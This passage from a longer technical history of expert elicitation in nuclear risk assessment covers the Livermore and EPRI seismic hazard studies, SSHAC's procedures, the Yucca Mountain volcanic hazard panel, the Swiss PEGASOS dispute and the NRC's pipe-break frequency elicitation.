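Ranking the sites correctly is enough to decide which plant to inspect first. But the absolute frequency, and often its mean estimate in particular, is needed to judge whether earthquakes are a serious danger compared with other accidents, or whether strengthening a plant is worth the money. The Department of Energy required the government nuclear sites it runs to use mean estimates.

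Livermore published a first explanation of the conflicting results in 1987. The two studies had set different minimum magnitudes for the earthquakes they counted and used different ground-motion models, and only Livermore had corrected for local soil. These differences explained why the results differed, but not why competent scientists with much the same data had chosen such different inputs.

Consultants found that a few high curves accounted for much of Livermore's mean for the Savannah River Site, a nuclear weapons complex in South Carolina. Their figures appear in the Department of Energy's *Jack Benjamin and Associates Summary Issues* (1992), part of its *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves*. Of the 2,750 curves in Livermore's result for the site, the highest alone supplied 13 percent of the mean, and the highest 21, fewer than one in a hundred, supplied about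 half.

On the highest curve, the site had a 1 in 7.6 chance each year of shaking harder than 0.25g, or about 13 times a century. The department thought this extremely high given the region's history. The consultants concluded that the gap between the two studies' means came from values the experts themselves had little belief in.

One of Livermore's ground-motion experts had also chosen a questionable model, which combined Californian data on how felt intensity relates to acceleration with eastern data on how intensity fades with distance. Another consulting firm, Risk Engineering, objected that the Californian relation might not hold in the East and wanted this expert dropped from the calculation. The model's predictions also generally differed from measurements of the 1988 earthquake at Saguenay, Quebec, although no single model fitted those measurements at all distances.

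### What changed when Livermore asked again

In 1992 and 1993 Livermore went back to its experts with different questions. The original questionnaire had used the Gutenberg-Richter relation, the usual description of how earthquakes become rarer as they get larger:

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *b* *m*

*N* is the number of earthquakes per year of at least magnitude *m*. Livermore had asked each expert for *a* and *b*, and then for the uncertainty in each. The hypothetical source above has *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, so each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. Suppose the expert thinks *b* could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2:

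| *b* | Earthquakes above magnitude 7 per year, if *a* stays at 3 | The same, if the number above magnitude 3.75 stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.2 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The highest rate is about 630 times the lowest in the middle column and 20 times the lowest in the right-hand column. The right-hand column is more realistic, because instruments have recorded many small earthquakes and any plausible line has to pass near the recorded number. A high *b* must therefore go with a high *a*. Budnitz and colleagues point out that experts can easily miss this if they state their uncertainty about *a* and *b* separately, without seeing the resulting curves.

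In the new round, the experts gave interviews instead of filling in forms. Each received plots of earthquakes from the last 30 to 40 years of instrument recordings and about 300 years of historical records, next to the curves implied by his earlier answers. The interviewers explained what had been wrong with the old questions. They then asked directly for a median and bounds on the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes. The first was 3.75, and the second was three quarters of the way from 3.75 to the largest magnitude the expert thought possible. The interviewers checked the answers against the historical record.

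Sobel reports that every expert's uncertainty shrank considerably at all magnitudes, while the preferred values hardly changed. At 0.2g, the new earthquake rates alone cut the mean hazard by a factor of about 5. New ground-motion answers cut it by a further factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site. Together, these changes lowered the mean by a factor of 5 to 30, which brought it much closer to EPRI's. The largest remaining differences were at sites with few earthquakes and sites on soil.

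The National Research Council panel attributed the original gap to the way Livermore had elicited its inputs, and said the gap later shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors. The evidence for this explanation is strongest for the earthquake rates, where the experts' best estimates stayed the same and only their stated uncertainty changed. It is weaker for ground motion, because Livermore held a workshop on the latest research before asking its revised questions, so some of the change may reflect new science. Budnitz and colleagues were more cautious and thought that no completely satisfactory explanation of the gap had emerged. The later agreement also does not show that either study was right.

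### Whose views the numbers should represent

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in early 1993, with Robert Budnitz as chairman. The sponsors first wanted the committee to reconcile the two studies. Once Livermore's new results had closed most of the gap, they asked for a general method instead. The committee concluded that such studies usually disagree because of how analysts organise them, and less often because of the earth science.

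Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, list the faults they found in earlier work. Experts had met too rarely and seen too little of what their answers implied. Nobody was clearly responsible for the combined result. Sponsors had fixed the rule for combining answers in advance. Some experts complained that the combination was a "black box". Experts had also received unclear instructions about whether to defend their own theories or evaluate everyone's.

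The committee mainly changed what an elicitation is meant to estimate. In NUREG-1150, analysts had averaged the beliefs of each panel's members. SSHAC instead aims to find what the whole technical community would believe if all its members had the panel's data and had joined its discussions. The result should capture the middle, bulk and extremes of those views, which SSHAC calls their center, body and range. A panel is therefore a sample of that community, and its average is only an intermediate step.

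This target also changes what the experts need to agree on. SSHAC distinguishes four kinds of consensus:

| | What all the experts accept | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One model or one value | This fault cannot produce more than magnitude 7 |
| 2 | One probability distribution | There is a 30 percent chance that it can |
| 3 | One distribution that represents the panel | Our views together come to 30 percent |
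| 4 | One distribution that represents the whole technical community | Our field's views together would come to 30 percent |

SSHAC seeks the last kind of agreement and expects it to be the easiest to reach, because experts who disagree about a fault can still agree on how widely views in their field differ. It warns against pressing experts to agree on the science itself, since that can hide real uncertainty.

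The committee tried this at two workshops on ground motion. Even after long discussion, the experts chose different models when they could use only one, but they assigned very similar weights when they could spread them over all the models. One participant remarked, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees." The workshops showed that discussion can remove misunderstandings, but they could not show whether the agreed answer was correct.

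### Four levels of study

Most seismic studies are small, and few sponsors can spend a million dollars or more on one. SSHAC therefore defined four levels of study. At the first three, a technical integrator (one person or a small team) judges the evidence and estimates the community's distribution.

| Level | How the work is done |
|---|---|
| 1 | The integrator reads the literature and relies on experience |
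| 2 | The integrator also talks to the people who hold the main views or know the site |
| 3 | The integrator brings these people together to debate |
| 4 | A panel of experts judges the evidence, and a technical facilitator/integrator runs the discussion and combines the results |

The choice of level depends on how uncertain, disputed and important the question is, as well as on money, regulation and public concern. Different parts of one study can use different levels. Budnitz and colleagues give the example of a bridge in southeastern Illinois. To estimate the shaking it might face, an integrator could read earlier studies of the region (Level 1). If a geologist claimed that ancient soil deposits showed a large earthquake every 250 to 500 years, the integrator could ask him how he had dated them and what others thought (Level 2). If federal money for strengthening the bridge depended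 on the answer, the integrator could bring the geologist and his critics together to debate the claim (Level 3), and still treat every other question at Level 1.

At every level, people in the study have defined roles. A proponent argues for a particular theory. A resource expert knows a certain method or body of data, such as the faults near the site. An evaluator judges how credible each competing theory is. An integrator estimates the distribution of views in the community and takes responsibility for that estimate. One person may play several roles but should always know which one she is playing. For example, a seismologist might present her own model as a proponent in the morning and then have to judge it against its rivals as an evaluator in the afternoon.

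### How a Level 4 study runs

SSHAC took the outline of its Level 4 procedure from NUREG-1150 but added far more discussion and gave the facilitator a larger role.

The facilitator asks professional societies and other experts to nominate candidates, and selects people willing to judge theories other than their own. The experts know in advance that they may be removed for supporting a single model regardless of the data, repeatedly arriving unprepared or becoming hostile to the others.

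In the early meetings, the experts compare theories and data before they discuss numbers. The facilitator tries to find out exactly what two experts disagree about, which may be a principle, a data set or the value of one parameter. In a technique called active listening, each listener must be able to explain a colleague's argument back to the colleague, whether or not the listener accepts it. These exchanges often reveal that the experts interpreted a question differently and do not disagree about the science.

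The interviews have two stages. In the first, the experts consider everyone's evidence and give their own best estimates and uncertainty. They then see and discuss one another's answers, and may revise their own. In the second, each expert estimates what the whole informed community would say. An expert might say, for instance, that most of her colleagues would give a higher figure than hers. The facilitator uses these second-stage answers to judge whether the panel as a whole leans to one side.

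The facilitator is responsible for the combined distribution and must defend it to the panel, reviewers and regulators. SSHAC does not intend the facilitator to be a "super-expert" who decides which theory is best, but in practice the difference is small because the facilitator may depart from a simple average.

Outside reviewers are therefore important. SSHAC recommends participatory peer review, in which they follow the study and comment on it from the start. If they see only the final draft and find a serious fault in how the experts were chosen or questioned, the team may have to repeat much of the work. But reviewers who spend a long time with a project may lose their objectivity. SSHAC accepts that risk most readily when the reviewers are checking the procedure. For the scientific content of a Level 4 study, it thinks a late review can be enough, since the experts have already challenged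 one another.

### Equal weights and the outlier

SSHAC prefers to give the experts equal weights, which spares the facilitator from having to say who is best. It does not take equal weights for granted, though. Budnitz and colleagues set three conditions:

- The experts are independent of one another, or else all depend on one another to the same degree.
- They are equally credible.
- Together they are a fair sample of the community.

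Experts in one field are rarely independent, so SSHAC tries to make them equally dependent by showing them all the same evidence and arguments. It relies on careful selection to make them equally credible. This approach loses some of the benefit of asking several people, as the hot leg discussion in NUREG-1150 also did.

The third condition led to SSHAC's best-known argument. In an earlier study, one expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale, would occur throughout a large region. (The committee's 1997 report places this region in the northwestern United States, and its 1998 article in the northeastern.) On a panel of five, equal weighting would give his view a weight of one fifth. Suppose the facilitator asks who else in the field agrees, and everyone, including the expert, concludes that he is the only one in a hundred who holds this view.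 To represent the community, it should then get a weight of one in a hundred.

A single outlying estimate can have a large effect on the mean. Suppose four experts estimate the yearly frequency of some level of shaking at 10⁻⁵ and a fifth estimates it at 10⁻². With equal weights, the mean is 2 × 10⁻³, or once in 500 years. If the fifth expert's weight is cut to 1 percent, the mean falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, or about once in 9,000 years, but that expert's estimate still accounts for about 90 percent of it.

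SSHAC has safeguards against abuse of this argument. An expert counts as an outlier only if they give an unusual answer, fail to support it with data or reasoning that the facilitator and the rest of the panel find solid, and have had every chance to show that others share the view. The committee expected such cases to be rare.

Still, the argument only establishes how to describe opinion in a field, not that the outlier is wrong. SSHAC also advises against spending time on experts whose answers are unusually low, since those answers barely affect the mean. A facilitator who follows SSHAC's advice will reduce the weight of high estimates and leave low ones alone, which mostly lowers the reported risk. The three sponsors, including the industry's research institute, wrote in their foreword that they preferred this to letting a single outlier drive the result.

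If numerical weights seem artificial, the facilitator may draw the combined distribution by judgment. For example, two experts may disagree because the first relies on evidence that the second thinks irrelevant. NUREG-1150's rule would have averaged their distributions at every point. A SSHAC facilitator who concludes that the evidence has no bearing on low values but may matter for moderate ones can follow the second expert for low values and move toward the first for moderate ones. The experts then see the result and can object. This method uses the experts' reasons, which averaging leaves out, but the result depends more on the facilitator.

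### The National Research Council's objections

The NRC had asked the National Research Council to review SSHAC's work while it was under way. The review panel liked the idea of a technical facilitator and was impressed by the two workshops. The panel thought SSHAC's most important message was that choosing experts carefully and handling their discussions skilfully can improve a study.

The panel thought SSHAC had written mainly for nuclear plants and other critical facilities, and that the full procedure was too expensive for anything else. SSHAC claimed to have learned from many past studies, but it cited only Livermore's and EPRI's, even after the panel asked for details. The panel also thought some of the recommended statistics were more refined than the data could justify. It questioned how useful the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is to people who use the results,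 since the distinction is sometimes unclear and depends on the model.

The panel wanted readers to treat SSHAC's mathematical methods for combining experts' answers as examples. Given how little anyone knew about the subject, it thought that combining answers by judgment might be at least as valid as using a formula. That supports letting the facilitator depart from equal weights, but two competent facilitators could then reach different results from the same interviews.

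In its most basic objection, which takes up one sentence, the panel said it was "not sure that experts can truly assess the view of the whole informed community". That view is hypothetical, since the community never receives the experts' data or takes part in their workshops, so nobody can check an expert's estimate of it. An expert who talks mostly to people who agree with her may also overestimate how common her view is. SSHAC's workshops showed that experts can answer such questions, but did not test whether the answers were accurate.

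### Later revisions and the 2024 guidance

In 2012 the NRC published NUREG-2117, a set of practical guidelines for Level 3 and Level 4 studies. In 2018 it replaced those guidelines and the original SSHAC report with NUREG-2213. The new version draws on about 15 years of seismic studies, adds detailed guidance for Levels 1 and 2, and covers when to update an existing study and how the method might apply to other hazards. According to the NRC, every operating nuclear plant in the United States now has a Level 3 study.

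SSHAC originally hoped that its procedure would keep results stable for five to ten years unless important new information appeared. A careful procedure can keep results from depending on who asks the questions, but changes in the science can still alter them a good deal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had used a median probability of 10⁻⁵ per year as its reference for earthquake design, based on the chance that shaking would exceed the design level at 29 eastern plants. According to the NRC's *Issue 199*, after preliminary work by the Geological Survey in 2004 the same figure appeared to have risen to 6 or 7 × 10⁻⁵, mainly because of better modelling of ground motion.

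In 2011 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to write agency-wide guidance on expert judgment. The staff tested a draft in three projects and published a version in 2016. The final text, NUREG-2255, appeared in November 2024. It is based on SSHAC and keeps the aim of representing the center, body and range of the technical community's views. Its ten steps largely overlap with those of NUREG-1150, and participatory peer review continues throughout the process.

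The guidance advises staff to use elicitation only if the benefit justifies the cost, even where data are too sparse to settle a decision. Elicitation may also be a poor choice if the field has too few experts to form a representative panel. The experts must disclose conflicts of interest and speak for themselves rather than their employers. They must also discuss the evidence with each other but stay independent enough to avoid groupthink, and these two requirements are in tension, as they were in SSHAC.

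It is less certain how well the method works outside earthquake studies. Budnitz and colleagues had expected it to suit volcanoes, floods, reactor safety and climate change. In NUREG-2255, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes many successful uses in other fields, but a few pages later it says that few people have yet adapted the method to other hazards. Its own three trials dealt with electrical cable fires, leaks through valves and human error.

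The guidance discusses the merits of linear and geometric pools but gives no mathematical method for combining several experts' distributions into one. It lists guidance on weighting experts as future work, so for now each project has to choose its own weights. Under SSHAC's procedure, a project can base that choice on expert selection, discussion and the facilitator's judgment, and does not have to test the experts on questions with known answers. The guidance also does not cover how much a regulator should rely on expert judgment when other evidence conflicts with it.

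## Yucca Mountain and the Swiss plants: large expert panels in use

Two large studies soon applied SSHAC's ideas. In 1996 ten volcano experts estimated how likely magma was to break into a planned waste repository in Nevada. From 2001 to 2004, panels of earth scientists assessed the earthquake hazard at the four Swiss nuclear plant sites. New field data later allowed a partial check of the Nevada estimates, while the Swiss study led to a dispute over what would count as a check.

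### The question at Yucca Mountain

The United States planned to bury spent reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste inside Yucca Mountain, a ridge about 160 km northwest of Las Vegas. The ridge is made of tuff, or hardened volcanic ash, from huge eruptions that ended about 9.5 million years ago. Since then only small basalt volcanoes have formed in the area. *Hazards and scenarios examined for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Freeze and Perry, 2014) lists seven cones from the last 1.6 million years, 8 to 47 km from the repository's edge. The youngest, Lathrop Wells, erupted about 80,000 years ago.

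The danger was that a new dike, a sheet of magma rising through a crack in the rock, would cut through the tunnels. A new eruption at one of the existing cones would not disturb the waste. Federal rules let the Department of Energy leave an event out of its safety assessment if its chance was below one in 100 million per year (10⁻⁸). Above that threshold, the department had to work out what magma would do to the waste, but the hazard did not disqualify the site.

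Two numbers give a rough estimate. Seven cones in 1.6 million years is one every 230,000 years, or 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ per year. By 1992, geologists at Los Alamos National Laboratory had estimated that about 0.28 percent of new volcanoes in the area would disrupt the repository. Multiplying gives

4.4 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.0028 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸

per year, which is so close to the line that a different count of old volcanoes could move it to the other side.

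The NRC's staff were wary of settling such questions by asking experts. In 1989 they criticised the department for relying too heavily on elicitation in place of measurements. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (NUREG-1563; Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) sets out the staff's position, which accepts expert judgment where the department has thoroughly considered other ways to get the information and found them impractical. The staff feared that elicitation could become an excuse for not gathering data, and they understood that the department already planned to gather less, partly because of budget cuts.

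### Ten models of the same volcanoes

Coppersmith, a hazard consultant, describes the 1996 study as the repository project's first expert elicitation and one of the first applications of the SSHAC method. Its report, *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, uses the same multiplication as the rough estimate, except that both factors vary from place to place:

ν = ∬ λ(*x*, *y*) P(*x*, *y*) d*x* d*y*

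Here λ is the yearly number of volcanic events per square kilometre at each point, P is the chance that an event there sends a dike into the repository, and ν is the yearly frequency of such an intrusion.

Each expert had to decide which past volcanoes to count, over what period and area, and how far dikes reach. Where an expert was unsure, the analysts drew a logic tree, whose branches are the alternatives, each with the expert's probability for it. The report gives a simplified example:

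| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the record | 3.2 million years (0.8) | 10 million years (0.2) |
| Area of the region | 10,000 km² (0.6) | 5,000 km² (0.4) |
| Number of past events | Higher count (0.5) | Lower count (0.5) |

If the shorter record, the larger region and a count of 13 events are right, and the repository covers 10 km², the frequency is

(13 ÷ 3,200,000) × (10 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹

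per year. That combination has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. The weighted average over all eight combinations is 4.4 × 10⁻⁹. The real experts' trees had thousands of branches.

Crater Flat, a basin with several young volcanoes, lies just west of the ridge, so an expert's estimate depended heavily on how they mapped the hazard. Some experts drew zones and assumed a uniform rate of volcanic events within each, and a boundary between Crater Flat and the ridge then kept the basin's high rate from applying to the repository. Others smoothed the map of past volcanoes, which spread some of Crater Flat's rate to the ridge. Most experts assumed the rate was steady over time, but three also considered a changing rate.

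The table shows the results in hits per billion years, a unit in which the regulatory line is 10.

| Expert | Mean | 90 percent range | A feature of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Thompson | 33 | 7.2 to 74 | There may be as many hidden events as known ones |
| William Hackett | 30 | 5.6 to 78 | On a 5-million-year record, the repository lies inside the active zone |
| Michael Sheridan | 18 | 2.9 to 47 | The Lathrop Wells eruption may not be over |
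| Richard Fisher | 18 | 3.4 to 41 | Only the last 1 or 2 million years count |
| Richard Carlson | 14 | 1.0 to 45 | The rate may change over time |
| Bruce Crowe | 11 | 0.74 to 35 | The repository lies inside an active zone on some maps only |
| Mel Kuntz | 9.9 | 0.32 to 31 | Most dikes are shorter than 5 km |
| George Walker | 5.8 | 0.97 to 15 | There may be up to four hidden events for each known one |
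| Alexander McBirney | 4.3 | 0.69 to 18 | Smoothing gives a much higher hazard than zones do |
| Wendell Duffield | 1.6 | 0.087 to 4.3 | Future events mostly stay within Crater Flat |
| All ten, equally weighted | 15 | 0.54 to 49 | |

### Which side of the line

The combined mean of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per year, or one hit in 67 million years, is one and a half times the regulatory threshold. The combined range runs from about a twentieth of the threshold to almost five times it. Six experts had means above the threshold and four had means below it.

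The method of averaging mattered less here than in the earthquake studies. The median of the ten means is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ and their geometric mean is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, both also above the line. Thompson's estimate, the highest, makes up only 23 percent of the sum. Treating each volcanic event as a point instead of a long dike made more difference, lowering the combined mean to 5.7 × 10⁻⁹, which is below the line.

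The department kept magma in its safety assessment. In 1998 its analysts simulated 300 cases in which a dike reached the repository, and in 17 of them an eruption released waste. The department had to do this extra analysis because the estimate was slightly above the threshold. If the estimate had wrongly fallen below it, the department could have left the consequences unstudied.

The analysts also examined whether a different panel would have given a different answer, as reviewers had suspected of NUREG-1150. In *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, differences between experts account for about a third of the total variance. The rest is each expert's own uncertainty, and the largest part of that comes from estimating a rate from so few eruptions. The analysts simulated 1,000 new panels, each made by drawing ten names at random from the original ten, with repeats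 allowed. They concluded that repeating the study would probably not give a significantly different result.

That conclusion is reasonable for the size of the estimate but weaker for whether it falls above or below 10⁻⁸. Judging by the ten published means, about one simulated panel in fifteen would have had a combined mean below 10⁻⁸. Resampling also could not reveal anything that all ten experts had missed, because every simulated panel was drawn from those same experts, who had the same data.

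### New data and the 2008 update

The panel had to guess how many volcanoes lay buried under the sediment of the nearby basins. Magnetic surveys can detect buried basalt, and drilling can date it. The project had planned ground surveys in the mid-1980s but deferred them because of limited funds and changing priorities, according to Rechard and colleagues. In 1999 an aerial survey suggested there might be more buried volcanoes than the panel had allowed for. The NRC asked for more information in 2002, and in 2004 the department began a detailed survey with drilling and convened a new elicitation. The project had relied for several years on expert judgment in place of data it could have collected, much as the NRC's staff had feared.

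The drilling was largely reassuring. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation of the probability* (2008) reports that most of the buried basalt was from the Miocene, which ended about 5 million years ago. The youngest buried volcanoes were about 3.9 million years old and lay 20 to 25 km south of Yucca Mountain. Since the Miocene, volcanoes had formed only to the south and west of the mountain.

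Even so, the experts' combined range widened to between about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 × 10⁻⁷, roughly doubling its upper end. The mean rose slightly and the median fell slightly. The experts had considered a broader set of theories about where and when volcanoes form, and more complicated dike shapes. One expert in *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) assumed that future volcanoes would form mainly within the Amargosa trough, a structure that contains Yucca Mountain.

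The range may have widened despite better data because the 1996 range was too narrow, which would fit the overconfidence researchers have found in other experts. It may also have widened because the second panel considered more theories than the new data could rule out.

In 1982, Los Alamos geologists put the frequency between 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, almost exactly the range the first panel gave 14 years later. Both groups worked from the same few volcanoes. Elicitation hardly changed the estimates, but it documented why informed people disagreed.

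A scientist could get a much higher number only by rejecting the local record as a guide. The State of Nevada supported its own researchers, and one of them, Ho, gave it four estimates. Three were between 1 × 10⁻⁸ and 3 × 10⁻⁸. The fourth was 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, and Rechard and colleagues explain that it in effect used the rates of more active volcanic fields, such as Lunar Crater, 150 km away.

Nevada's team supported the state's concern with a physical argument that the magma came from a deeper layer than federal scientists believed. Smith, a member of the team, compared the federal scientists' shallow pockets of magma to raisins in an interview with the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Volcanism stops once the raisins are gone, but the deeper layer would have "an infinite number of raisins".

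Duffield gave the lowest probability of any expert on the panel but still did not find the site acceptable. In *doe and the volcano*, a letter to the magazine High Country News, he wrote that using Yucca Mountain would bring an "uncomfortable" level of volcanic hazard. His model implied one hit in about 600 million years, but the panel had estimated only how likely a dike was to reach the site. Duffield was worried about what would follow if magma met groundwater and exploded, and he objected that the department had left such explosions out of its later simulations.

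The volcanic estimate never reached a final licensing decision. The Obama administration and Congress ended the project's funding in 2010. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Completes Yucca Mountain Safety Evaluation Report*, the NRC's staff finished their safety review in January 2015 and recommended against authorising construction because the department had not met certain land and water rights requirements.

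### PEGASOS and the Swiss dispute

Switzerland requires its nuclear plants to assess their earthquake risk, and the country had its first probabilistic hazard study in 1990, according to Klügel (2005), in *Case Studies in Switzerland*. The nuclear regulator, now called ENSI, later required a more thorough investigation. The plant operators carried it out as PEGASOS, using SSHAC's most elaborate procedure, Level 4. Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it*, call it one of the largest seismic hazard studies ever conducted.

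Four teams of three experts described the earthquake sources. Five other experts judged how strongly the ground would shake, and four more judged how the soil at each site would change the shaking. PEGASOS put the hazard well above the earlier estimates, though the two are hard to compare exactly because the older studies measured shaking by intensity, a scale based on damage and on what people feel, while PEGASOS used acceleration. Its results were widely spread, which tends to raise the mean, as it did in Livermore's first study.

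Jens-Uwe Klügel worked at Gösgen, one of the four plants that PEGASOS covered. In a 2005 critique in Engineering Geology, he reported that the preliminary results had failed every geological and scientific benchmark he had tried. He thought some of the problems were general, and he wanted the Swiss industry to study them before deciding whether to use SSHAC's procedures without correction.

Musson and colleagues, several of whom had worked on PEGASOS, replied that Klügel had attacked the study before its report was public, so readers could not judge his account. They also argued that his benchmarks were separate hazard calculations, often with questionable assumptions, and that differing from the PEGASOS results did not make them tests of the study.

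Musson and colleagues were right that a second calculation is not an observation. If two calculations disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. But their argument did not show that PEGASOS was correct. Both sides also had a stake in the dispute, since Klügel's employer would have to act on the results and several of his critics had helped produce them.

ENSI's *PEGASOS* assesses the study mostly favourably. The regulator used the results to improve the plants' earthquake safety and suggested refinements that could reduce the spread. The operators then paid for the PEGASOS Refinement Project, also at Level 4, and had their risk analysts adopt its final results. ENSI later updated its hazard assumptions again and required new safety cases from the plants.

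### Checking such small numbers

An estimate that magma would reach a repository once in 67 million years can't be tested by waiting, but the rock already contains a long record. The tuff where the repository would go is about 13 million years old, and geologists have found no dikes in it. If dikes arrive at a constant rate ν, the chance of finding none after a time *t* is e^(−ν*t*).

| Assumed frequency per year | Dikes expected in 13 million years | Chance of finding none |
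|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 13 | 0.0002% |
| 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ (Ho's highest) | 4 | 2% |
| 10⁻⁷ (top of the 2008 range) | 1.3 | 27% |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ (the 1996 mean) | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ (Duffield) | 0.02 | 98% |

The empty record rules out a frequency of 10⁻⁶, which some researchers had proposed, and makes Ho's highest estimate doubtful. But it fits the panel's mean and Duffield's estimate almost equally well, so it cannot show whether the true frequency is above or below the regulatory threshold. The 300 reactor-years without a core melt had the same limitation in the 1970s.

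Another approach is to forecast a period that is already over. NRC's *Evaluating Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain* includes maps from such a trial, in which Crowe used the volcanoes that formed 6 to 4 million years ago to predict those of the following 2 million years. A trial like this can check estimates of how often and where volcanoes form in the region, the panel's two largest sources of uncertainty. But the forecaster already knows what happened, and this was only one trial.

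Earthquakes provide more data, because moderate shaking is common. In *A Comparison between the Forecast by the United States National Seismic Hazard*, Mak and Schorlemmer (2016) tested the Geological Survey's national hazard maps against shaking since 2000. They point out that a test at a single site is unlikely to detect an error in the forecast unless the error is large. For example, 20 years of records at one plant have only a 0.2 percent chance of including shaking with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. If the true probability were ten times higher, there would still be a 98 percent chance that the records included no such shaking.

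They therefore pooled the data from each region. For California, they used almost 100,000 records of 1,775 earthquakes from 690 stations. For the central and eastern states, which had almost no suitable instrument records, they used reports the public had filed online. Peak acceleration was generally consistent with the maps in both regions. For slower shaking, which matters more for tall buildings, the maps matched the eastern reports but seemed to overstate the hazard in California.

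Pooling the stations' records still provides too little data on the rare shaking that matters most for nuclear safety. The Californian stations had each run for 5 to 13 years, for a total of roughly 6,700 years. Even if their records were all independent, that would be too short to expect one case of shaking with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, and they are not independent, because one earthquake shakes many stations. At Yucca Mountain, the department's analysts were most concerned with shaking that had a yearly probability between one in a million and one in 100 million.

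Mak and Schorlemmer distinguish tests of a whole hazard model from tests of its components, and recommend both. Component tests are possible even when the final event is too rare to observe. Seismologists can compare a ground-motion model with recorded earthquakes, and geologists can drill into a magnetic anomaly to find out whether it is a young volcano. But a model with well-tested components can still be wrong if it omits a source of earthquakes or magma that nobody has found.

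## Estimating how often large reactor pipes break

There is more evidence about reactor pipes than about buried volcanoes, because inspectors regularly find cracks and small leaks in the pipes. But by the early 2000s, no large pipe in the main cooling circuit of a commercial reactor had broken. The NRC asked twelve experts how often they expected such breaks to happen, because it was considering relaxing one of its basic safety rules.

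### The rule and the missing frequencies

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a reactor loses cooling water faster than its normal supply can replace it. American plants must have emergency cooling that is sufficient even if the largest pipe in the circuit, about 30 inches (76 cm) across in most pressurized water reactors, instantly breaks in two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829, 2008) describes such a break as extremely unlikely. Preparing for it took resources that might do more good elsewhere.

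In 2003 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to consider designing for a smaller break, and in 2004 told them to use expert elicitation to help choose its size. One option was the size at which breaks have a mean frequency of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, according to *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2004), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the commissioners.

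The staff therefore needed a frequency for each size of break, but the NRC's latest estimates grouped all breaks above 6 inches together. Those estimates were calculated by multiplying the frequency of leaks by the chance that a leaking pipe breaks. That chance was estimated as 2.5 divided by the pipe's diameter in millimetres, or 2.5 percent for a 100 mm pipe. This formula was meant for fatigue cracks, and the method missed pipes that break without leaking first. For example, flowing water can thin a pipe wall until it bursts, as happened to an 18-inch feedwater pipe at Surry in 1986.

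Fracture models, which simulate how cracks start and grow, had a different weakness. In one comparison, moving a crack from tough steel to more brittle weld metal changed the calculated probability of failure by a factor of up to 100,000.

### Base cases and ratios

The staff listed 55 candidates, approached 25 and chose 12. The panel included specialists from reactor manufacturers, a utility, consulting firms, American laboratories, and safety organisations in Sweden and Germany. Each member had at least 25 years of relevant experience. They considered normal operation and the ageing of materials but not earthquakes, and they assumed that plants would follow the rules and keep running much as before.

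The panel first defined a set of base cases so that its members would not have to state tiny frequencies from scratch. Each base case was a particular component with a particular kind of damage. Five were piping systems, such as a hot leg with corrosion cracks in its welds. Four panel members then calculated how often each pipe would break, two from operating records and two mainly from fracture models.

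William Galyean, who used the records, started from 2,647 years of American reactor operation without a pipe break of even the smallest size. He in effect counted the zero as half an event, a common statistical convention, which gives

0.5 ÷ 2,600 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁴

per year. He divided this among the plant's components according to their share of past cracks and leaks, and lowered it by a factor of about three for each step up in break size.

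For the smallest breaks, the two estimates from records agreed within a factor of ten in all five cases. The fracture models sometimes differed much more, by seven orders of magnitude for a nozzle that injects water into the cooling circuit. Victor Chapman had assumed that the sleeve protecting the nozzle from sudden temperature changes was intact, while David Harris had assumed it had failed. When Harris also tried an intact sleeve, the gap shrank to three orders of magnitude. Most panelists who used the base cases chose the ones calculated from records.

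The interviewers then asked how much more or less likely other breaks were than a base case. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's worked example, an expert compares the pipes that cool a reactor after shutdown with the cracked hot leg:

| Size of break, at least | How many times as likely as in the hot leg |
|---|---|
| ½ inch | 100 |
| 1⅝ inches | 50 |
| 3 inches | 20 |
| 7 inches | 10 |
| 14 inches | 5 |
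| 31 inches | 0 |

The ratio falls because most of the damage seen in these pipes came from mechanical fatigue, which tends to cause small breaks. It reaches zero because the pipes are too narrow for the largest break. If the smallest break had a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year in the hot leg, the expert's answer would imply a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year in the shutdown pipes.

For each ratio, the experts gave a median and 5th and 95th percentiles. The analysts usually assumed that a base case could be wrong by a factor of three either way. If an expert's ratio could be wrong by a factor of ten, the product could be wrong by a factor of

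exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 10)²)) ≈ 13

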